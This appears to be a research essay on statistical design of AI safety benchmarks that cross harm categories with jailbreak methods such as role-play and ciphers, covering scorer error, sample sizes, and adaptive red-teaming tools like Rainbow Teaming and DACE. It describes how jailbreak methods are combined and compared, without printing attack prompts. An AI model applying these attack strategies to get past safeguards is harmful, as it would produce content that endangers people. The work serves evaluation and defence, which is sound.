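The idea is that if "fraud" scores really measure a model's behaviour on fraud, two benchmarks should agree about which models are worst on fraud. They should agree more closely than fraud scores agree with hate scores on a single benchmark. The test has four steps:

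1. Rank the models by unsafe-response rate for each harm on each benchmark.
2. For one harm, correlate the rankings from every pair of benchmarks that include it, and average the results. This is the convergent correlation.
3. Within each benchmark, correlate the ranking for that harm with the ranking for every other harm, and average the results. This is the discriminant correlation.
4. Check whether the convergent correlation is higher. If it is, the harm passes.

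Four of the ten harms passed:

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
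| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The count of four is less informative than it looks, because with 13 models a pass by 0.003 and a failure by 0.026 are practically the same result. High discriminant correlations can also be genuine, since a model that refuses very little will rank badly for every harm. The panel included three models whose tendency to refuse had been removed, which probably raised all the correlations.

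For privacy, political campaigning and hate, the five benchmarks barely agreed on which models were worst, although all of them took their categories from companies' usage policies. The test can't show whether the prompts or the scorers caused the disagreement, since both differ between benchmarks. Either way, a claim such as "role-play works better on fraud than on privacy" could easily depend on whose privacy category the tester used.

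### Judges and the uncertainty of AILuminate scores

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, April 2026) uses a variance decomposition to estimate how much judges contribute to the uncertainty of an average safety score. The data are 141 usable responses from four models to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Three judge models scored each response several times, under different wordings of the grading instructions.

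| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between the responses | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |

Three of these four sources involve judges, and together those three account for about 73% of the variance. The share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

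The 16.7% threatens a grid more than the largest share does. A judge that is strict about particular responses may be strict about particular harms or formats, whereas one that is equally strict about everything raises all the cells and leaves the pattern mostly intact. The analysis doesn't show whether strictness varies by harm or format, and it doesn't account for a judge favouring one tested model over another. None of the three judges was AILuminate's official scorer, so the percentages describe what happens when a tester picks a judge, not the error in published grades.

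### The MLCommons scorer

For the October jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared their scorer with human labels on 859 responses. It missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to cause more false alarms.

If those error rates held in the main test, the formula would be:

reported rate = 0.836 × true rate + 0.379 × (1 − true rate) = 37.9% + 0.457 × true rate

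No reported rate could then be lower than 37.9%, even for a model that never gave an unsafe response. The benchmark reports 18.65% under attack and 11.08% in plain form. Rearranging the formula gives the usual correction for scorer error, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

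Correcting the benchmark results with the scorer's error rates from the labelled set gives a true rate of −42% under attack and −59% for plain requests. A rate can't be negative, so the scorer's error rates must have been different on the benchmark. If the miss rate was still 16.4%, the false-alarm rate under attack was at most 18.65%, less than half the rate on the labelled set.

The two sets of responses differed. The labelled ones came from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 systems, and included none from two attacks that the team added later. The share of safe responses that were clear refusals may also have differed. Suppose the scorer never flags a clear refusal but flags half of all other safe responses. Its false-alarm rate is then 37.5% if a quarter of the safe responses are clear refusals, but 10% if four fifths are.

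This kind of variation could affect the benchmark's main results. Suppose the true violation rate was 8% both with and without attacks, and the scorer missed 16.4% of violations in both cases. False-alarm rates of about 5% on plain requests and 13% on attacked ones would then produce the whole resilience gap of 7.57 points. That is an extreme case, but Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to score, so scoring errors quite likely inflate the gap somewhat.

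Differences between harms could have the same cause. The scorer flagged only 3 of the 192 plain responses about violent crimes, so it made at most three false alarms there. If role-play turned many of the refusals into harmless crime stories, and the scorer flagged some of those, those errors would exaggerate the largest gap in the benchmark. The published error rates aren't broken down by harm or attack, so readers can't check whether this happened.

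Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's errors may vary across attacks, hazards and systems, but consider it stable enough for grades, which compare each system's unsafe-response rate with that of a reference system. But even a constant error doesn't cancel out in a ratio. If a system's true rate is 2% and the reference system's is 4%, the system has half the reference rate and earns a grade of "Very Good". If the scorer wrongly flags 10% of each system's safe responses as unsafe, the reported rates are 11.8% and 13.6%, and the grade falls to "Good".

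### Human labels across the grid

The most direct remedy is to have people label some responses for every harm and every method, including plain requests. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a sample, in which eight people labelled 2,869 responses covering every combination of model, attack type and harm category. Labels for every harm and every method can show that a scorer is unreliable on hate or on role-play, but a tester also needs labels for hate requests made through role-play to find out whether it is unreliable only on that combination.

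The labelled responses should be a random sample from the main test, drawn within each cell if necessary. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a conveniently chosen set can be wrong when some kinds of content are harder to label. It also shows how much false alarms matter when violations are rare. If one response in a thousand is a violation and the scorer flags one safe response in a thousand, about half of the flagged responses are safe. For the plain violent-crime requests, someone could read all three flagged responses in a few minutes, then check a sample of the other 189 for misses.

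Comparing error rates precisely takes many more labels. Crayton estimates that a tester needs about 20 safe responses per condition to detect a difference as large as that between 2.6% and 33.3%, but about 292 to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The 859 MLCommons labels would come to about 78 per harm if the team spread them evenly. That could reveal a scorer that fails badly on one harm, but not modest differences in error rates between harms.

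A tester who has separate error rates for each condition can apply the correction formula to each condition's score, but the result may be too imprecise to use. When Crayton corrected a difference of 11.3 points this way, the estimate fell to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is weak, because the formula divides by a small number. Human labels on the same seeds in both conditions are a better basis for an important comparison.

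### Several scorers on the same grid

A tester can also run several scorers on every response and calculate the interaction separately for each scorer. This needs no new responses from the tested models. If role-play looks worse for fraud than for hate under all the scorers, one scorer's quirks are unlikely to explain the difference.

Adding more prompts doesn't remove a pattern that the scorer creates. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of answer quality and isolated the error that arises when some judges favour some systems. Adding judges reduces this error, but adding questions doesn't. Likewise, a scorer that is too harsh on hate under role-play will be just as harsh on the next thousand examples. Better instructions can also help. On matched material, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own scoring protocol cut the number of judges needed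 for a reliable score from 18 to 3. Zhou and colleagues reduced one judge's errors from changes of tone about tenfold by telling it to grade only harmful content.

Several scorers can still make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were consistently wrong when compared with human labels. Human labels are therefore needed even where scorers agree, though checking where scorers disagree is an easy way to find the cells that need them most.

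### Separate scores for endorsing and enabling harm

The MLCommons scorer already rates approval of a harm (Legitimization) separately from practical help with it (Enablement), but the published rates combine the two. For most harms, a response that condemns a crime and then gives usable instructions counts the same as one that encourages the crime without giving any useful detail.

Publishing the two rates separately for each cell would make an interaction much easier to interpret. If role-play raised Legitimization for violent crimes but left Enablement unchanged, the models would be approving of violence more often in character without giving more practical help. A developer might still want to fix that, but it is less urgent than models giving instructions that work.

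The separate scores are harder to assign than the final verdict. When nine people labelled the same 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 for Legitimization and 0.63 for Enablement. People can agree that a response is unsafe while disagreeing about why, because a 2 on either scale makes it unsafe. Separate rates would therefore need clearer guidelines and more than one labeller per response. A single person labelled most of the 859 responses.

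Separate rates would also remove a difference between harms that comes from the scoring rules, which don't count Legitimization for privacy or sexual content. An attack that made models more approving but no more helpful would raise the rate for violent crimes but not for privacy or sexual content, even with a perfect scorer. Comparing all eleven harms on Enablement alone would show how much of the difference in their resilience gaps comes from this rule.

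## What full crossing costs, and the alternatives

Estimating the rate for one cell reliably takes many prompts, and comparing cells reliably takes more. Full crossing can therefore require far more prompts than a flat category list, although the difference depends on what the tester wants to find out.

### How many prompts a cell needs

Suppose a model's unsafe-response rate is about 20%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points between two cells, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the responses are independent, the formula is:

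prompts per cell = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the unsafe-response rate, d is the difference, and 7.85 is a constant that follows from the 80% power and the 5% significance level. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the formula gives about 250.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes chance errors from four cells instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and the tester needs about 500 prompts per cell. For a grid of 11 harms and 8 methods, counting plain asking as a method, the totals for each system are:

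| What the tester wants to detect | Prompts per cell | Prompts for all 88 cells |
|---|---|---|
| A method's average effect over 11 harms, if it is 10 points | 23 | 2,000 |
| A 10-point difference between two cells | 250 | 22,000 |
| A 10-point interaction | 500 | 44,000 |
| A 7-point interaction | 1,025 | 90,000 |
| A 5-point interaction | 2,000 | 176,000 |

The October MLCommons benchmark used 24 seeds per harm. For a single system, that is about enough to detect an average effect of 10 points, but the smallest interaction detectable with the same reliability is about 46 points.

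Smaller interactions need many more prompts to detect. If role-play adds 10 points for fraud and nothing for hate, the interaction is 10 points. If it also adds 3 points for hate, the interaction is 7 points and each cell needs twice as many prompts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes the same calculation for experiments on people. When a second condition weakens an effect by 70% instead of removing it, each cell needs four times as many participants as in the original two-cell study.

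*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on another statistics blog, compares interactions with main effects. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, which requires 4 times the sample. The post also assumes that the interaction is half as large, which requires another factor of 4. That assumed size may be too low for safety tests, because the interactions in the four studies compared earlier were all larger than at least one of the main effects.

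Testing many interactions at once requires even more prompts. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a medical trial with 15 interaction tests, which had a better than even chance of producing at least one false positive. An 11-by-8 grid has 70 independent interaction effects, so a tester who checks them all at the 5% threshold should expect three or four false positives. Dividing the threshold by 70 corrects for this but raises the number of prompts needed per cell from 500 to about 1,140.

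Choosing a few comparisons before running the test reduces the number of prompts needed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, describes such planned analyses as much more reliable than those suggested by the data. It also recommends publishing the estimated size of each effect with a confidence interval. The number of prompts also depends on which comparisons are chosen. Comparing role-play's effect on fraud with its average effect on the other ten harms takes about 275 prompts per cell, while comparing it with the effect on hate alone takes 500.

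All these figures assume a perfect scorer. If the scorer misses 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a real interaction of 10 points is measured as 8.5, and the tester needs about 750 prompts per cell. Some of the budget for prompts may be better spent on a second judge. On one benchmark of answer quality, Anand found that two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77.

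For chat models, 44,000 prompts is a large but realistic test. The first MLCommons benchmark had 43,090, and the whole AILuminate family has 59,624, according to MLCommons. Full crossing can require far more tests for agents. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents with 22 attack families and 35 scenarios, in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. Crossing every family with every scenario would have required 770 cells, or 385,000 conversations at 500 per cell.

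### Reused seeds and similar seeds

Sending the same seeds under every method lowers the number of prompts, because each seed's own difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. If a seed's plain and role-play responses have a correlation of 0.45, the number needed falls by 45%:

500 × (1 − 0.45) = 275 prompts per cell

The whole grid then needs about 24,000 prompts, roughly as many as the AILuminate safety benchmark has in each language, but only about 3,000 different seeds, because every method uses the same ones. The 0.45 correlation comes from the test in Indian languages described earlier, and other tests could have very different correlations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which comparing models on the same questions was several times more powerful. The saving disappears if the seeds that succeed with an attack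 are completely different from those that succeed without it.

Similar seeds raise the number. Five rewordings of one request for a fake review provide less information than five different fraud requests. The usual correction divides the number of responses by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of responses in each group of similar items and r is the correlation within a group. If 500 seeds consist of 100 ideas with five rewordings each, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the 500 seeds give about as much information as 227 independent ones. When the tester reuses seeds across methods, r is the correlation between the changes a method produces, because comparing methods on the same seeds mostly cancels out differences in seed difficulty.

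Even a low correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in judge models, has 8,387 scores on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within an item was only 0.066, but the scores provided only as much information as about 870 independent ones.

Ignoring this grouping makes results look far more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for grouped items, and *evalci* (2026) reports that these can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors. Cutting a standard error to a third of its size takes nine times as many independent groups.

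A tester can't know these correlations before collecting data, so a small first run helps plan a larger one. Maple and colleagues describe the October benchmark as a "design study" in this sense, meant partly to measure how much variation comes from the seeds, attacks, systems and scorer. They point out that the 24 plain seeds per harm are the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge.

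### The case for a flat list

Laws and company policies often define forbidden content by subject, so testing a model against a list of harms shows fairly directly which rules it breaks. AIR-Bench's 314 categories, for example, come from such documents. A grid can use the same categories as its rows, and the average for each row shows the same thing. But crossing 314 categories with 8 methods at 500 prompts per cell would take about 1.26 million prompts. A tester would have to merge categories first, and might then miss a weakness confined to one of them.

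Flat lists also take little work to run and are easy to read. MLCommons intends its benchmarks partly for purchasers and policymakers, and has tested 109 models with them. Someone choosing among that many models probably wants one grade per model rather than 88 rates. But a tester can run a grid and still publish a grade for each harm, with the rate for each cell in an appendix for developers.

Full crossing can also require fewer extra prompts than it seems. A flat list of 12 harms with 24,000 prompts has 2,000 prompts per harm. A tester could divide those 2,000 among 8 methods, with 250 in each cell, and the average for the harm would still come from 2,000 responses. The main drawback is that the rate for plain requests would be less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.9 to 2.5 points. For a company whose users nearly all ask plainly, that loss of precision may outweigh the benefit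 of testing the other methods.

The best argument for leaving a grid incomplete is that some harms deserve much more effort than others. Experts who can write and judge realistic requests about biological weapons are scarce, and they are more useful working on those requests than on misspelled insults. FAR.AI's leaderboard takes this approach. But studying one harm in depth still requires varying the method. An evaluator who wants to know how easily a model will help with a weapon has to try several ways of asking, which amounts to testing one row of the grid thoroughly.

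### Attackers who choose the best method

A more fundamental objection is that a real attacker will choose the method that works best. If role-play gets weapons instructions 40% of the time and ciphers never do, the attacker will use role-play, and the failure of ciphers doesn't reduce the risk. On this view, a safety test should report only the highest rate for each harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses a measure of this kind, ranking models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak.

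This is a good argument against relying on averages, but not against crossing. To find the best method for each harm, a tester has to try the methods on each one, even if the separate rates are later withheld for security reasons. Running only the method with the best overall average can miss the highest rate for a particular harm. In the counselling study, for example, running only X-Teaming would have missed TAP's higher rates for toxic language on three models.

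Testing only the most extreme version of each method can also miss failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, damaging the images and the questions in 400 combinations. Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under each kind of damage alone and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, but they got 11% to 14% of those questions wrong under some milder combination. The study tested accuracy, not safeguards, but a mild disguise could similarly get a harmful request past safeguards where a heavy one would make the request unreadable.

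Small cells also inflate the highest measured rate. Suppose eleven methods all have a true unsafe-response rate of 15% for some harm, and the tester sends 24 prompts under each. By chance, the highest of the eleven measured rates will average about 27%. With 250 prompts per method, it will average under 19%. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, contains an extreme example, a 100% attack success rate based on three cases. A tester can avoid this bias by using one set of seeds to pick the strongest method and a fresh set to estimate its rate.

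Even an accurate maximum across methods underestimates a persistent attacker's success rate, because someone who fails with one method can try the next. If the eleven methods in the example succeeded independently, at least one would work on 83% of requests, although none works on more than 15%. The real figure would be lower because some requests are hard under every method.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that individual attack strategies succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 50.7% of the time, but at least one of ten strategies succeeded on 94.9% of harmful requests. A tester can calculate the second rate only by trying several methods on the same requests, which a crossed design already does.

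### Running part of the grid

**Fractional designs** run a planned subset of the combinations. They are most useful when there are at least three factors. For example, three harms, three methods and three languages make 27 combinations, but a tester could run these nine:

| | Plain | Role-play | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | English | French | Hindi |
| Harassment | French | Hindi | English |
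| Defamation | Hindi | English | French |

Every harm appears once with each method and once with each language, so the averages are balanced. However, the design cannot separate interactions from other effects. Fraud under role-play appears only in French, so a high rate there could be because role-play works especially well for fraud or because the model is weak in French. If interactions are large, even the averages can be misleading.

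With only two factors, harm and method, a design that covers every pair of levels has to include the whole grid, so it saves no runs. Wan and Wang note the same problem when each altered image is paired with each altered question. They treated the kind and strength of alteration as separate factors, which let them cover every pair of levels with 25 of the 400 combinations.

Because they had run all 400, they could check how many vulnerable questions they would have found with different choices of 25. A vulnerable question is one that survived each kind of damage alone but failed under some combination.

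| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Found, Qwen2.5-VL | Found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of levels | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

Balanced coverage did better than chance but worse than starting with the strongest damage. A design that estimates averages well can therefore be mediocre at finding failures.

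**Spreading methods over seeds** keeps every cell but tests each seed under only some of the methods. For instance, a tester with 700 fraud seeds could send each one plainly and under one of seven attacks, with 100 seeds per attack. This takes 1,400 prompts instead of the 5,600 needed to send every seed under all eight methods. The tester should assign attacks at random, with equal numbers of seeds per attack within each harm. The tester can still compare the plain and attacked versions of every seed, but the results in each attack cell are less precise. Because each attack is tested on different seeds, the tester also can't compare two attacks on the same seed or count how many seeds would succeed under at least one of several attacks.

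Some incomplete grids are unbalanced. BLINDSPOT pairs an attack with a scenario only if the scenario has the tools and permissions the attack requires. This avoids meaningless tests, but the average for each attack comes from a different set of scenarios, so an attack could look strong because it fits the easier ones.

**Pooled models** use the rest of the grid to steady the estimate for a small cell. In a simple version, the estimate lies between the cell's own rate and the rate predicted from the averages:

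pooled estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = variance of true interactions ÷ (variance of true interactions + sampling variance)

Suppose the measured rate for hate under role-play is 40%, the averages predict 20%, and true interactions have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 24 prompts in the cell, the weight on the measured rate, w, is about 0.49 and the pooled estimate is 30%. With 250 prompts, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 38%. Pooling reduces false alarms across the grid, but if the true rate is 40%, the estimate from 24 prompts is 10 points too low. A tester looking for rare, severe weaknesses should publish the raw rate beside the pooled one.

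A pooled model also can't estimate an interaction that its equation leaves out. For example, Ford and colleagues let the effect of language vary with the attack technique and with the harm category, but included no term for combinations of technique and harm.

**A broad screen followed by depth** uses most of its prompts on the cells that look suspect. In the 88-cell grid, a tester could send 50 prompts in every cell and treat any cell with at least 14 unsafe responses as suspect. If the usual rate is 20%, about ten ordinary cells will reach that threshold by chance. The tester then takes 500 new seeds for each suspect cell and sends each seed both plainly and under the suspect method. With ten suspect cells, the test takes 14,400 prompts, about a third as many as the full grid.

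This approach misses some moderate weaknesses. The screen would catch a cell with a true rate of 40% about 97% of the time, but a cell at 30% only about two thirds of the time. The first readings in the suspect cells are probably too high, for the same reason that the highest of eleven readings is, so the follow-up needs new seeds.

Results from earlier models can help testers choose which damage to try first. For the two Qwen models that Wan and Wang tested, an order learned from other models found more vulnerable questions than any approach that ignored past results, and almost as many as an order learned from the same model's results on other images. Its advantage over starting with the strongest damage was largest when few queries were allowed. With ten queries per question, it found about 70% of vulnerable questions, while starting with the strongest damage found 30%. Testing a new model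 on 300 questions would take 10,000 to 13,000 queries, but collecting the earlier models' results from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000.

Safety testers who have old grids could try the same method with little effort. It may work less well for them, because the strongest attack on one model can fail almost completely on another, as MML did on DeepSeek-VL2. The method also leaves the parts of the grid where earlier models were safe until last, so it is slow to find new weaknesses.

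### Adaptive filling of a grid

An adaptive test uses each result to decide what to try next. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applies this idea to attacks on language models. Its program keeps an archive with a cell for each combination of risk category and attack style. It rewrites existing prompts to suit other cells, and replaces the prompt in a cell when it finds a more effective one. The archive stops the search from producing only variations of a single successful attack.

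Yu and colleagues use a similar grid in DACE, with 12 risk categories and Rainbow Teaming's 10 attack styles. They train an attacking model and a defending model in turns. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in neglected cells. In the emptiest cell, a successful attack earns the full bonus and a failed one earns half. Near the end of training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the 120 cells, compared with 46% for an earlier method called MAGIC.

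Those percentages make the spread look more even than it was. Yu and colleagues also report entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread across the grid. DACE's entropy is equivalent to using about 32 cells equally, and MAGIC's to using about 29. DACE visited many more cells than MAGIC but put most of its attacks in a few of them. Its final stored pool was more even, equivalent to about 74 cells.

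DACE is a training method, and its grid doesn't provide unsafe-response rates. The pool holds only attacks that worked, so 50 entries in a cell might have taken 60 attempts or 6,000. An adaptive search is good at showing that a weakness exists, but measuring how common it is requires sampling the cell separately.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, adapt the difficulty of the prompts instead. Their Dynamic Boundary Evaluation combines plain requests with techniques such as role-play, and looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time. These are the most informative, because a prompt that a model always passes shows only that its limit is higher. The method has 875 plain harmful requests and 397 techniques to combine with them. Using three techniques at a time gives about 10 million sets for each request, which is too many to run them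 all.

The researchers compare models on a shared scale of difficulty. They sent each prompt 40 times to each of nine reference models, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of passing = model's ability − prompt's difficulty

A new model first answers prompts from the existing bank. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, the program searches for about 50 new prompts near its limit and adds them to the scale. Falcon-H1R-7B was far better at refusing harmful requests than any reference model. A quick adaptive test put its ability at 4.91, and adding the new prompts lowered the estimate to 3.12.

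The method places a model efficiently on one scale but does not show where the model is weak. The equation assumes that a prompt is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. If one model is unusually bad at refusing fraud under role-play, the result appears as poor fit to the equation, not as a specific weakness. Estimating a separate ability for each combination of harm and method would reveal the weakness, but would again require filling the cells.

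A tester could also adapt the number of prompts in each cell while keeping the ordinary unsafe-response rate as the measure, but might then stop testing a cell too early. If the model happens to refuse the first ten fraud requests in French, a program that looks for failures will move to other cells, and the recorded rate will stay at zero. Setting a minimum number of prompts for every cell limits this error, and running fresh seeds in the most important cells gives an estimate that the search hasn't influenced.
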